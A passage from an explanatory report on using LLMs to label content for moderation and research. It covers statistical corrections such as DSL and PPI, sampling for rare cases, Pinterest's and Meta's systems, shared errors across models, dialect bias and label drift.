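Here g_i is a prediction of the gold label from the silver label and any other information, a_i is the item's chance of selection, and R_i is 1 if an expert labelled it and 0 otherwise. The predictions come from a separate model trained only on gold labels from other parts of the data.

Suppose g is 0.31 for every page the labeller marks, and experts check one in five of those pages. An unchecked page keeps the value 0.31. A checked page gets about 3.8 if it is dangerous and −1.2 if it is harmless. These values make no sense as judgements of single pages, but their average is right even if the predictions are poor. The team can also use them as the outcome in a regression, for example to test whether dangerous advice is more common on forums.

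Egami and colleagues tested DSL on 17 datasets labelled by Flan-UL2, a model from 2023. Using 100 gold labels per task, they estimated how common each category was. Four of the results are below. *Coverage* is how often a 95% interval contained the true value, so it should be about 95%. *Typical error* is the root-mean-square error.

| Task | Labeller's accuracy | Bias of silver labels | Coverage of silver labels | Typical error, gold alone | Typical error, DSL |
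|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misinformation | 77.6% | 9.0 points | 0.6% | 5.0 points | 4.3 points |
| Emotion | 70.3% | 2.0 points | 67.2% | 3.7 points | 3.2 points |
| Power relations | 60.8% | 26.6 points | 0% | 5.0 points | 4.9 points |
| Toxicity | 56.6% | 34.8 points | 0% | 5.0 points | 4.9 points |

DSL's bias was 0.1 points or less on all four, and its coverage was between 94% and 96.2%. On toxicity, however, it was barely more precise than the 100 gold labels alone. The correction kept a bad labeller from biasing the estimate, but it couldn't add information that the silver labels lacked, so a better labeller would have helped more. Accuracy doesn't reliably indicate bias, though, since the labeller was less accurate on emotion than on misinformation but had a much smaller bias on emotion.

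Most extensions from 2025 and 2026 are designed to get more from the silver labels or the gold budget. *Predictions as Surrogates* (2025) learns a flexible translation from silver to gold instead of using a single weight. Chen and colleagues' result implies that this can't improve on PPI++ for yes-or-no labels, so the benefit has to come from richer information, such as graded scores. *Surrogate-Powered Inference* (2025) adds a rule for choosing which items to send to experts. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) replaces the Rogan-Gladen formula with a maximum-likelihood method that constrains the labeller's errors. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) comes with an R package, pppower, for calculating how many gold labels a study needs.

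### Choosing gold labels when cases are rare

Of 2,000 random pages, only about 20 are dangerous and about 58 are marked. Experts therefore spend nearly all their time on pages that are harmless according to both the labeller's output and common sense. DSL allows pages to have unequal chances of selection, so the platform can get much better results for the same money.

It first has the LLM label 100,000 random pages, for $1,000. About 2,880 get a mark. It then sends experts 600 of the marked pages and 1,400 of the unmarked ones, choosing at random within each group. Each marked page in the expert sample stands for 4.8 pages, and each unmarked one for about 69. If experts find 188 dangerous pages among the marked ones and one among the unmarked, the estimate is

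(188 × 4.8 + 1 × 69.4) / 100,000 = 0.97%.

The standard error is about 0.10 points, roughly half that of PPI++ with a random gold sample. Matching it with random gold labels alone would take nearly 10,000 pages and cost almost $50,000 instead of $11,000.

The 600 and 1,400 come from a standard rule in survey sampling, which makes each group's sample proportional to

group's share of pages × √(q(1 − q)),

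where q is the share of that group that is dangerous. For the marked pages this is 0.0288 × √(0.31 × 0.69), or about 0.013, and for the unmarked ones it is 0.031. The team doesn't know q in advance, but a small pilot gives a good enough guess.

Checking only the marked pages measures precision, but not how many dangerous pages the labeller missed. Even a sample of 1,400 unmarked pages would contain only one or two dangerous ones on average, and none about a quarter of the time. If the team found none, 0.2% of unmarked pages could still be dangerous, which would raise total prevalence from 0.9% to 1.1%. Because these counts are so small, the team should use exact binomial limits instead of the usual plus-or-minus formula.

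The team can divide the unmarked pages by a student classifier's scores and check more of the suspicious ones, provided it also checks some of the least suspicious. Sending experts only the items with the lowest confidence violates DSL's condition because most items then have no chance of selection.

Without the weights, the team would estimate prevalence at 9.5% (189 dangerous pages out of 2,000) and the labeller's false-positive rate at 23% instead of 2%. For the same reason, the team can't use a golden set built to cover many kinds of content to correct estimates for live traffic unless they recorded how likely each item was to be included.

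### How uncorrected labels change conclusions

Researchers often use silver labels to compare groups, and differences in the labeller's errors can then look like differences between the groups. Suppose 1% of pages on both clinic websites and forums contain dangerous advice, but the labeller wrongly marks 2% of harmless clinic pages and 4% of harmless forum pages as dangerous. It will mark about 3% of all clinic pages and about 5% of all forum pages. With 10,000 pages of each, that difference is more than seven standard errors, so it would be highly statistically significant in a standard test. As *Benchmark Illusion* (2026) notes, another model would make different errors, so the finding may depend on which LLM the researcher chose.

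Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, measured how often this happens. They collected 37 labelling tasks from 21 social science datasets and had 18 LLMs label the texts with several prompts each, producing 13 million labels. They then tested 2,361 hypotheses about whether a category was significantly more common in one group of texts than in another, such as whether Conservative manifestos contain more right-wing economic positions than Labour ones. They ran each test with the human labels and again with each set of silver labels, and counted how often the conclusions differed.

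| Source of labels | False differences | Missed differences | Reversed differences | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26% | 32% | 4% | 31% |
| Llama 3.1 (70 billion parameters) | 26% | 32% | 5% | 32% |
| Llama 3.2 (1 billion) | 26% | 59% | 16% | 50% |
| Random labels | 8% | 93% | 4% | 53% |

The first column covers hypotheses for which the human labels showed no significant difference, and the next two cover those for which they did. The overall risk weights these two sets of hypotheses equally. Random labels produce few false differences because their errors are unrelated to the groups being compared. GPT-4o's labels produce false differences far more often than the 5% expected from a significance test, which suggests that its errors varied between groups.

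More accurate labels led to fewer wrong conclusions on average, but on one task even an F-score of 0.96 left a 16% risk of a wrong conclusion. High agreement between human annotators didn't predict a lower risk, and a labeller that passed the Alternative Annotator Test could still lead to wrong conclusions. Results close to the significance threshold were the least reliable.

Baumann and colleagues use the term "LLM hacking" for any wrong conclusion, intentional or not, that results from the choice of model, prompt or settings. Deliberate manipulation would be easy, because for 94% of the hypotheses where there was no real difference, at least one of their combinations of model and prompt produced a statistically significant one. With only the seven best models, the figure was still 70%. They recommend that researchers commit to a model and prompt in advance and report every combination they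 try.

They also tested 21 ways of using human labels to reduce the risk. Replacing some silver labels with gold ones left false differences at 30% or more. With 100 gold labels and no silver ones, the rate was about 10%. DSL also reduced it, and *confidence-driven inference*, a related method that chooses items for experts partly by the LLM's stated confidence, brought it down to about 5%. But the corrected methods missed many more real differences than the uncorrected mixture did, with miss rates up to 60 percentage points higher. Using 1,000 gold labels alone gave the lowest overall risk, about 20%.

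That last result is a reason not to expect too much from corrections, but it doesn't show that silver labels are useless for measurement. The datasets were small, and 1,000 gold labels could make up as much as 70% of one, so conclusions from gold labels alone naturally resembled those from the full set of human labels. On a platform with 10 million pages, 1,000 gold labels would cover only 0.01%. Corrected analyses also miss more real differences partly because their intervals account for errors in the silver labels, while an uncorrected analysis treats every silver label as certain. The human labels had errors too, though Baumann and colleagues removed texts on which annotators disagreed. Much stronger LLMs have since replaced the ones they tested, which should reduce the risk, but the study gives no reason to assume that the remaining errors will be the same in every group.

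*A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* points to the software packages ppi_py for PPI corrections and dsl for DSL corrections.

### Pinterest's daily measurement

Pinterest has used silver labels to measure prevalence every day for over a year. Dobi and colleagues measure prevalence by views, so a violation nobody saw doesn't count. They found only a weak correlation between this measure and confirmed user reports, probably in part because people rarely report forbidden content they went looking for.

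Each day, the system gives every item that received a view a sampling weight,

w_j = C_j^ν × (r_j^γ + ε),

where C_j is its number of views and r_j is a risk score from the models that Pinterest uses for enforcement. The exponents ν and γ control how much views and risk matter, and the small constant ε keeps items with very low scores in the draw. New items without a score get a typical one. To sample from a stream of billions of views, the system gives each item a random key, −log(U)/w_j, where U is a random number between 0 and 1, and keeps the m items with the smallest keys. It never has to hold the full list in memory.

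An LLM then labels the sample, using a prompt with about 3,000 tokens (word fragments) of policy and instructions. To undo the uneven sampling, the system divides each item's views by its chance of selection, p_j:

prevalence = Σ (C_j y_j / p_j) / Σ (C_j / p_j).

If both exponents are 1 and ε is negligible, each sampled item counts in inverse proportion to its risk score. For example, a sample might contain 200 violations with a risk score of 0.5 and 800 harmless items with a risk score of 0.01. The violations count for 2 each and the harmless items for 100 each, so estimated prevalence is 400/80,400, or 0.5%, even though violations make up 20% of the sample. In production, including the risk score raised the share of violations in the sample by 6 to 11 times across three policy areas.

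The confidence interval depends on how much the weighted results vary from item to item. For each draw, the system calculates

e_i = (C_i y_i − estimated prevalence × C_i) / p_i

and divides the variance of these values by m and by the square of the average C_i/p_i. The square root of the result is the standard error. A violation with a very low risk score is rare in the sample but has a huge weight, so a single one can move the day's estimate noticeably. Pinterest monitors how uneven the weights are and keeps the sampled items so that people can inspect the influential ones. When it updates the risk model, it calculates prevalence with both the old and new scores to confirm that only the width of the interval changes. The same sample also gives separate estimates by country, age of content and part of the site.

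Policy experts review the prompt before a measurement starts. After that, Pinterest relies on the golden-set tests described earlier and on reviewers who label a random part of each day's sample.

The system labels more than a million items a day, about 100 times the human rate, and labels arrive within 24 hours instead of days or weeks. Dobi and colleagues report that it cuts labelling time about 15-fold and cost more than 10-fold, or about 95% per thousand labels. Tian and colleagues report a saving of more than 30-fold, but they compare the LLM with three reviewers voting on every item. As a result, Pinterest can now measure prevalence daily instead of monthly or quarterly. With between 10,000 and 100,000 labels a day for each policy area, it can detect week-to-week changes of 5% to 6.5%.

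### Parity with reviewers, and the missing correction

Dobi and colleagues write that the labeller performs "on par with human review", with accuracy within about 3.2% of human reviewers and an F-score within about 0.5%. They cite Tian and colleagues, who found GPT-4.1 lower on both measures by exactly these numbers of points on the adult-content golden set. Their claim therefore seems to rest on GPT-4.1, which had a false-positive rate 20 points higher than a single non-expert reviewer's.

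Both statements can be true of the same labels. GPT-4.1 also found 9 points more of the violations, which nearly makes up for its false alarms when the golden set has many violations. As with GPT-5, it would not make up for them where violations are rare. The false-positive rate matters far more than the F-score for measuring rare content.

The gap on live traffic is probably much smaller, because Pinterest deliberately fills its golden set with edge cases. If the labeller marked an extra 20% of ordinary harmless views, measured prevalence would exceed 20%, and Pinterest would almost certainly have noticed. The company has also since moved to newer models, and its production systems combine several. It is therefore plausible that the system works well, but only the error rates from the daily human checks could confirm it, and Pinterest hasn't published them.

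Even when the false-positive rate is low, false alarms can make up most of the estimated prevalence. In the sample of 1,000 items above, suppose the labeller finds every violation but wrongly marks 2% of the harmless items. That adds 16 false alarms to 200 correct marks, so its precision in the sample is 93%. But in the prevalence estimate, each false alarm counts as 100 items and each violation as 2. Estimated prevalence rises from 0.5% to 2.5%, and four-fifths of it is false alarms. Concentrating the sample on risky items reduces sampling error but does not change this bias.

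Dobi and colleagues include the Rogan-Gladen correction as an option, but in production they prefer to keep the measure simple and monitor the labeller's error rates over time. The published intervals therefore account for sampling error but not labelling error. This is a reasonable choice for detecting sudden changes, provided the error rates stay constant, because the correction is unstable when violations are rare.

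The error rates would have to stay very constant. On the invented platform, a rise in the false-positive rate from 2% to 2.2% would raise the marked share from 2.88% to 3.08%, a relative increase of 7%. That is enough to trigger a weekly alert at Pinterest's thresholds with no change in the content. A real change is harder to see, because true prevalence would have to rise by about 20% to raise the marked share by 6%. Dobi and colleagues acknowledge that labelling quality and shifts in topic often cause more of the daily variation than sampling does, and that a larger sample doesn't help in those cases.

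Pinterest already collects most of the data it needs for a better correction. It could take the weighted average difference between human and LLM labels in its daily checks and add it to the estimate, as PPI and DSL do. One day's checks would probably be too few for rare violations, but Pinterest could pool a month or a quarter of them and publish a corrected level alongside the daily series. The corrected figure would be only as accurate as the reviewers' labels, so policy experts would need to label at least some of those items.

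## When labeller, classifier and test share the same errors

If a team with few gold labels tests its student classifier on silver ones, the test counts any errors the student shares with the labeller as correct. Suppose the invented platform's student copies the labeller exactly and marks the same 288,000 of the 10 million pages. It scores 100% for accuracy, precision and recall on a silver test set. But only 90,000 of the pages it marks are dangerous, so its true precision is 31%, and it misses the same 10,000 dangerous pages as the labeller.

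A flawless student would do worse on this test. It would mark the 100,000 truly dangerous pages, of which the labeller marked 90,000. Its precision on the silver test would therefore be 90%, but its recall would be only 31% (90,000 of the 288,000 pages the labeller marked), and a team choosing between the two students would reject the flawless one. This is *circular evaluation*, in which predictions are tested against labels from the same source, or from a source with the same faults.

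### Random, systematic and shared errors

A *random error* is unrelated to an item's content, as when a labeller gives the same borderline page different labels on two runs. On a silver test, such errors lower the score of any good classifier. A *systematic error* recurs on items of a certain kind, such as when a labeller wrongly flags every page that quotes dangerous advice in order to correct it.

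A *shared error* occurs when two sources get the same item wrong in the same way. Student classifiers learn their labeller's systematic errors, and LLMs trained on similar text often make some of the same systematic errors. On a yes-or-no question there is only one wrong answer, so two sources that are both wrong always agree.

The prompt can also cause shared errors. In *MultiSoc-4D*, Pramanik, Antu and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok label Bengali social media comments, and told all four to answer "No" when unsure whether a comment was hateful or sarcastic. The models often agreed, but mostly on "No", and their chance-corrected agreement on sarcasm was about zero. They marked 1.85% of comments as hateful, compared with 9.2% in the researchers' reference labels. The true shortfall is uncertain, because the paper describes these labels as human-calibrated but also lists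 human calibration as future work.

### How much agreement between models is worth

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two models accept the same false claim. If they wrongly accept shares p₁ and p₂ of false claims, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, they both accept a share

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁) p₂(1 − p₂)).

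The first term is the overlap expected by chance, and the second is the extra overlap from correlated errors. With error rates of 10% and 5%, both models are wrong on 0.5% of items if their errors are independent. This rises to a maximum of 5% if the less accurate model repeats all of the other's mistakes.

Suppose the invented platform adds a second labeller with the same error rates as the first and acts only on pages that both mark. If their errors are independent, both will mark 0.04% of harmless pages and 81% of dangerous ones, and precision will rise from 31% to 95%. If their errors have a correlation of 0.56, both will mark 1.1% of harmless pages and 86% of dangerous ones, and precision will rise only to 43%.

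That correlation is a real measurement, though from another task. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 which of two chatbot responses was better, on 400 pairs with a known answer. Each model was right 91% to 93% of the time. They made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. The researchers convert the average correlation ρ̄ among n models into an equivalent number of independent ones:

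n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ̄).

The value for these three models is 1.4, which describes how much independent information the group provides. It doesn't predict the accuracy of a vote.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied the same formula to nine models from seven families. The models classified sentence pairs by whether one sentence implied the other, contradicted it or did neither. The reference label was the majority view of 100 people.

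| Study | Models | Average error correlation | Equivalent independent models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli | Nine from seven families | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| Hossain and colleagues | Five small open models, two prompts each | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| Hossain and colleagues | GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| Hossain and colleagues | Six leading models and five small open ones | 0.19 | 3.8 |

Kohli's nine models were unanimous on 319 of 1,000 sentence pairs, and wrong on 9.1% of those. If their errors had been independent, they would have been wrong on about 0.02%. Rewording the prompt or reversing the order of the labels barely changed the equivalent number of independent models, and asking for step-by-step reasoning reduced it to 1.9. Panels of ten people also shared errors, but less so, and were equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8 independent people. Many of the pairs were ambiguous,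 so some of the models' "errors" were readings that a minority of people shared. Ambiguity doesn't fully explain the overlap, though, because the nine models were still equivalent to only 2.7 independent ones on pairs where at least 80% of people agreed.

Faulty reference labels can also inflate the error correlation, since a wrong reference makes every correct model appear wrong on the same item. Hossain and colleagues flipped up to 10% of the reference labels for their small open models and saw little change, but those models were already wrong on more than a third of the pairs. Faulty references matter much more for accurate models. If two models each made independent errors on 5% of items and 3% of the reference labels were wrong, their errors would appear to have a correlation of 0.33. The true correlation for the three leading models may therefore be lower than 0.56.

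Choosing models from different companies gives only limited protection against shared errors. In Hossain and colleagues' tests, the average error correlation was 0.42 among leading models from different providers and 0.40 among three Gemini models. Gorbett and colleagues trained small classifiers, called probes, on the internal activations of 15 open models. With one type of probe, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the rate at which both accepted a false claim fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, that rate rose slightly. Much of the overlap comes from the models' individual error rates, so choosing a more accurate second model can help more than choosing a more dissimilar one.

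*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), a large comparison of models, found that the more accurate ones had more strongly correlated errors.

In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4%. On a safety dataset, the three leading models tested by Hossain and colleagues averaged 71% accuracy, but their majority vote was right 68% of the time. A vote of all 11 models did slightly better, at 71.3%, because the small open models made different mistakes.

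Gorbett and colleagues also describe a way to find some shared errors without gold labels. They give each model a claim and its opposite separately, such as "x is larger than y" and "x is smaller than y". A model that accepts both must be wrong about one, so two models that accept both share an error. A platform could ask whether a page is dangerous and, in a separate request, whether it is safe. The check misses consistent mistakes, such as answering "dangerous" and "not safe" about a harmless page. After correcting for the models' tendency to say yes, the researchers found that the check caught 30% to 78% of the shared errors in the models' written answers, depending on the dataset.

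### When rankings survive

Silver labels may still show which of two classifiers is better, even if both scores are wrong. Let e be the labeller's error rate, u a student's error rate and b the share of items on which both are wrong. With two labels, they agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

agreement = 1 − e − u + 2b.

If the student's errors are independent of the labeller's, b equals e × u, and agreement falls steadily as u rises, provided e is below one half. The better student then scores higher on average. The ranking can reverse if the worse student shares more of the labeller's errors. Suppose the labeller is wrong on 2.1% of pages. Student A is wrong on 3% of pages, including 0.2% that the labeller also gets wrong. Student B is wrong on 4%, including 1.5% that the labeller also gets wrong. Student A agrees with the silver labels on 95.3% of pages and student B on 96.9%,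 so the worse student ranks higher.

Rankings are safest when the differences between classifiers are large and the labeller's errors affect them all equally. *LLMs Judging LLMs* (2025) similarly proves that, for two-level scores, the correct ranking can be identified if the judge behaves the same way towards every candidate. In a simulation in *BigO(Bench)* (2025), a coding benchmark, label errors common to all models moved their scores by nearly the same proportion. These errors rarely changed the order except between close pairs, though in one setting 9 of 66 pairs switched places. *XL-SafetyBench* (2026) also found that rankings stayed stable when labels were flipped at random, but notes that this doesn't rule out systematic bias.

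Tests with real labels found similar results. *Incremental Pooled LLM Evaluation for Cost-Effective Retrieval Model Selection* (2026) compared 11 search systems on four datasets, 220 pairs in total. LLM and human labels disagreed about which system was better in 27 pairs, and 20 of those disagreements were within the noise of the human labels. The scores themselves can still be badly off. In *Can Programs Replace LLM Judges?* (2026), labels from one classifier raised the score of every search system tested and ranked the systems less accurately than another set of labels did.

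### The case-notes audit

*Synthetic Longitudinal Case Notes for Human Services* includes 250 hand labels that allow a direct check of its silver test. To predict a client's most urgent need, the study trained classifiers on real notes, notes from a pipeline that imitates the structure of real cases, or notes that an LLM wrote from a one-line prompt. Another LLM, Qwen3, supplied the silver labels for the real notes in both the training and test data.

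The author who labelled the 250 test notes saw neither the silver labels nor any predictions. The table shows each classifier's F-score averaged across categories, and that score divided by the score of the classifier trained on real notes.

| Training data | Silver test, 6,254 notes | Gold test, 250 notes | Silver ratio | Gold ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real notes | 0.528 | 0.598 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
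| Structured pipeline | 0.438 | 0.502 | 0.83 | 0.84 |
| One-line prompt | 0.267 | 0.388 | 0.51 | 0.65 |

The ranking stayed the same even though nearly a third of the silver labels differed from the author's. The main result, a ratio of 0.83, changed only to 0.84 on the gold set. This is good evidence that the structured pipeline beats the one-line prompt, though the gold set is small and the 95% interval for its ratio runs from 0.74 to 0.94.

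The bottom row is less reassuring, because the classifier trained on one-line-prompt notes gained 0.12 between the silver test and the gold test, while the other two gained 0.06 and 0.07. It was the only one whose training labels had no connection to Qwen3. Qwen3 labelled the real notes, and the structured pipeline drew its cases from patterns in Qwen3's output. Shared errors may therefore have favoured those two classifiers on the silver test. The different samples could also explain some of the change, since the gold test covers only 250 of the 6,254 notes.

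One author did all the coding for the audit. He or she gave identical labels to 25 repeated notes, which shows consistency, but a second coder might have labelled notes with several needs differently. Agreement with the silver labels was 85% on housing and only 2 out of 10 on the catch-all category "other". The audit also replaced only the test labels, so it can't show how much better the classifiers would have been if trained on gold labels.

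### Meta's data-classification system

Circular evaluation is a particular danger for systems that keep revising themselves. In June 2026, Meta described how it tries to prevent this in a system that classifies its own data for privacy controls. The system has to decide, for example, whether a field called "age" holds a person's age, which needs protection, or the time a temporary file may remain in storage. Missing a personal field leaves that data unprotected, while wrongly flagging a field can needlessly restrict a whole data pipeline.

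Software first collects evidence about the field, such as the code that uses it, where its data comes from and which team owns it. It then summarises the strongest evidence for and against each classification in a brief. For a field containing email addresses, the brief might give a weight of 0.9 to an annotation that says the data looks like email, and 0.3 to the fact that an infrastructure team owns it. Better evidence helped more than better prompts. Showing the model the relevant code reliably fixed the "age" error, but rewording the prompt didn't.

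Fixed rules decide about 85% of requests in a few milliseconds. An LLM decides the other 15%, which takes seconds and roughly 400 times as much computation per request. The LLM therefore accounts for nearly 99% of the computation, but the whole system uses only about 15% of what it would need if the LLM decided everything.

Meta gradually turns the LLM's reliable decisions into new rules. A simple pattern becomes a candidate if it matches at least two fields and at least 80% of the matches have the same label. Patterns that combine several conditions need ten examples and 95% agreement. Each candidate must then pass a test on human-reviewed labels and a trial in "shadow mode", where the software records its decisions without applying them. A person must approve any rule that could weaken protection. In one trial, a broad rule increased the share of automatic decisions but lowered recall on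 a sensitive category, so the team narrowed the rule before launch.

Several safeguards deal with errors that could otherwise reinforce themselves.

| Safeguard | Failure it addresses | Failure that can remain |
|---|---|---|
| Hide existing privacy labels from the LLM and from learned rules | The LLM repeats an old label and seems to confirm it | Other evidence contains the same old mistake |
| Keep human-reviewed labels apart from model recommendations | The LLM's mistakes become the standard for testing it | Reviewers misread the policy or defer to a model |
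| Have a different, larger model judge each case in three ways | Mistakes specific to the classifier or to one prompt | Mistakes that both models make |
| Slow or stop revisions when agreement falls | Updates that make the labels worse | Mistakes that leave agreement high |
| Remove one piece of evidence at a time and reclassify | Decisions that depend on one weak clue | Decisions that several misleading clues support |

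Meta's engineers scored one round of changes against the same model's earlier labels, and the system appeared to improve. When they scored it again on a frozen set of human-reviewed labels, they found that it had moved away from the intent of the policy. The second test revealed this because people had set the standard independently of the model.

The three judgements are less independent than they may appear, because they all come from one model. With one prompt the model labels directly, with another it criticises the evidence first, and with the last it may use only metadata such as ownership and data flow, without names or descriptions. Hossain and colleagues' results for small open models are mixed on how much a second prompt helps. On one dataset, errors from two prompts to the same model were slightly less correlated than errors from different models, but on another they were clearly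 more correlated. Meta's metadata prompt probably adds the most, since it makes the model use different evidence, but none of the prompts can supply knowledge that the model lacks.

The system chooses its next step partly from Cohen's kappa between the majority judgement and either the reviewed labels or the classifier's own output. It continues revising while quality is good, widens its audit if the labels seem noisy, freezes changes if quality falls for two or more rounds, and halts for human help if the labels or categories seem fundamentally wrong. When the classifier and judge make the same mistake, kappa between them stays high, so it can't reveal the error. Comparing the judgement with reviewed labels can expose it if the reviewed set includes that kind of field.

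People at Meta also review cases where confidence is low, the judgements disagree, or the data may belong to a rare and sensitive category. If a new product stored health data under an unfamiliar code and both models confidently called it technical data, none of these triggers would apply. Meta also checks a sample of decisions against reviewed labels every night, so it could catch such a case, but its account doesn't include the sample size or any error rates.

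### Languages, dialects and groups

Errors that are rare overall can be common for one group of people. *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (Törnberg, 2026) tested this with 35 short texts, each written in both Standard American English and African American Vernacular English (AAVE). Each pair had the same content, so any difference in labels came from the dialect. On average, 19 LLMs called the AAVE versions toxic 9 percentage points more often, and 18 of the 19 showed a gap in that direction. All 19 were less likely to call the AAVE versions professional, by an average of 77 points.

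Even if "professional" partly means "written in standard English", that can't explain the gap in toxicity. The toxicity result comes from only 20 pairs of invented messages, and the models all date from 2025 or earlier, so the gap on ordinary posts with current models could be smaller or larger. It would be serious even at half the size. If a labeller wrongly marked as toxic 2% of harmless posts in standard English and 6.5% of those in the other dialect, speakers of that dialect would have their harmless posts marked more than three times as often.

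An ordinary gold check would probably miss this. In a random set of 250 posts, about 12 would be in a dialect that makes up 5% of the platform, and a 9-point gap would add about one false alarm. Törnberg makes the same point about small validation samples. Gold labels can contain the same bias. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026), a review of moderation research, describes a 2019 study in which people were significantly less likely to call a tweet offensive when they knew its probable dialect. Matched texts avoid the problem because both versions should get the same toxicity label, whatever it is.

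Pooled scores can also hide differences between models. For *What Majority Labels Hide*, Bazaid and Zubiaga (2026) collected 6,731 YouTube comments in three Arabic dialects (Saudi, Egyptian and Moroccan) and had three native speakers of the relevant dialect judge whether each comment was sexist. GPT-5.6 Terra and small classifiers trained on the human labels had fairly similar F-scores, but GPT-5.6 Terra labelled too many comments sexist, including religious advice about modest dress, while the small classifiers missed implicit sexism. Performance was lower on Egyptian Arabic, and neither the mix of comments nor the strength of the dialect fully explained the gap.

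The gap between languages can be much larger. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Fact-Checking LLMs on Multilingual Evidence* (2026), a Llama model checked claims with 80% accuracy in English and 18% in Romanian. Machine-translating the Romanian into English raised accuracy to 51%, so language caused much of the problem, but translation didn't solve it. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) found that LLM and human labels differed by more than 5% in 6 of 10 languages. The target of a comment can matter too. *Rating the Raters* (2026) found that LLMs needed more evidence to mark comments about some groups as hateful than comments about others.

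A platform therefore needs error rates for each large language or dialect. Measuring a false-positive rate of 2% to within one percentage point takes about 750 harmless gold items, which would cost the invented platform about $3,750 per group. Matched texts are a cheaper way to decide which groups to check first.

### Drift and the expiry of old labels

Even a well-tested labeller can become less accurate. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) distinguishes *data drift*, a change in the material that arrives, from *concept drift*, a change in the right answer for the same material. New slang for a drug is an example of data drift, and an innocent phrase becoming a recognised insult is an example of concept drift.

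According to *OLAF* (2025), a provider's updates can also change the labeller's behaviour while the model's name stays the same. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* advises researchers to record the model version and prompt, which helps trace such changes but can't prevent them.

Tian and colleagues use two tests at Pinterest, one on new gold items and the other on a frozen version of the golden set. Combining the two can help show a team whether the content or the system has changed.

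| Frozen set | New gold items | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Stable | Stable | No important change |
| Stable | Worse | New kinds of content, or a harder selection of items |
| Worse | Worse | A changed system, perhaps with changed content as well |
| Worse | Stable | A changed system that mainly affects older kinds of item |

The items Pinterest selects may well be harder, because it deliberately picks ones unlike those already in the golden set. A random sample of recent posts would give a fairer comparison.

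The frozen set can reveal small changes because the team compares labels item by item. Suppose a labeller's accuracy on 500 frozen items falls from 90% to 88%. Chance could easily produce a gap of that size between two different samples of 500. But if 15 labels on the frozen items changed from right to wrong and only 5 from wrong to right, chance alone would produce a split that uneven only about 4% of the time. Some labels change on every run, so the team should first run the unchanged system twice to learn how many.

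*Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) gives an example of such monitoring. The labeller's kappa with human labels falls from 0.61 to 0.58 after a model update, which counts as a pass. After a change in numerical precision, it falls to 0.53, which triggers a warning and a recalibration.

A frozen gold set can't reveal concept drift. If a phrase has become an insult since experts labelled it harmless, the labeller may still agree with them, and both labels will be out of date. A policy change causes the same problem until experts relabel the set.

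Silver labels go out of date in the same way, because each one records how a particular model applied a particular policy on a particular date. A model upgrade also makes measurements from before and after it hard to compare. If a new labeller halved the invented platform's false-positive rate from 2% to 1%, the share of marked pages would fall from 2.88% to 1.89%. A chart that joined the old and new labels would show dangerous advice falling by a third, even though the actual amount had not changed. Running both labellers on the same pages for a while would show the size of the jump, and statistical correction with gold labels from each period could remove it.

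Replacing old silver labels is usually cheap. The platform could relabel its 100,000 popular pages and 100,000 random long-tail pages for $2,000, then retrain the student and have it label the remaining pages for another $98. To do this reliably, it has to store the model, prompt, policy version and date with every label, and record which labels were copied or set by a rule. Otherwise, a copied label could still reflect the old policy long after the team had replaced the original.

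## When a silver label may stand in for a human decision

Silver labels are so cheap that a platform may want to act on them directly and remove a marked page without paying anyone to look at it. The argument for letting an LLM replace the reviewer has four premises:

1. The LLM does at least as well as the reviewer when both are tested on gold labels.
2. The golden set represents the cases that the LLM will decide.
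3. The LLM's mistakes cost no more than the reviewer's.
4. People can find the mistakes and reverse them.

If all four premises are true, the platform gets decisions that are at least as good, sooner and for much less money. But good evidence for one premise does little to support the others, and most of what companies publish is about how well the LLM matches reviewers.

### Meta's shift to LLM review

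Meta is trying this substitution on a large scale. In March 2026, it announced that over the next few years it would use more advanced AI systems to enforce its rules and rely less on outside vendors (Meta, 2026). Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) names Accenture as one of the vendors that supply its human moderators. According to Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026), an AI system takes over only after it has consistently beaten the existing ones in every test. People will still write the policies, train and check the models, and make the final decision on reports to the police and on appeals against disabled accounts.

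By June, LLMs were handling half of the requests that Meta used to send to human reviewers, according to a Financial Times report retold in heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026). Meta planned to raise that to about 90% for some types of content by the end of the year. The plan also covers adverts, according to the headline of MediaPost's *Meta To Use LLMs For Majority Of Content, Ad Review* (2026). The Financial Times's sources said that Meta wanted to save billions of dollars to help pay for its AI investments. Meta denied this and said its reason was quality, because LLMs made 13% fewer errors than people in its tests and found 10% more violations.

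Some Meta employees think the change is too fast. In The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*, one insider says that the models still remove or hide harmless posts and that there is too little oversight. Internal critics also say that Meta lacks good enough performance measures, which the company disputes. The insider's account can't establish an error rate. Meta's percentages can't either, because they are relative to a human error rate that the reports don't give. With 13% fewer errors, the error rate would be 8.7% if reviewers get 10% of decisions wrong, and about 26% if they get 30% wrong.

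### Matching a reviewer

Meta says it compares its AI systems' decisions with those of its most experienced reviewers, which is a harder test than a comparison with ordinary reviewers. But the models learned partly from reviewers' past decisions, so a misreading shared by the models and the reviewers could count as correct.

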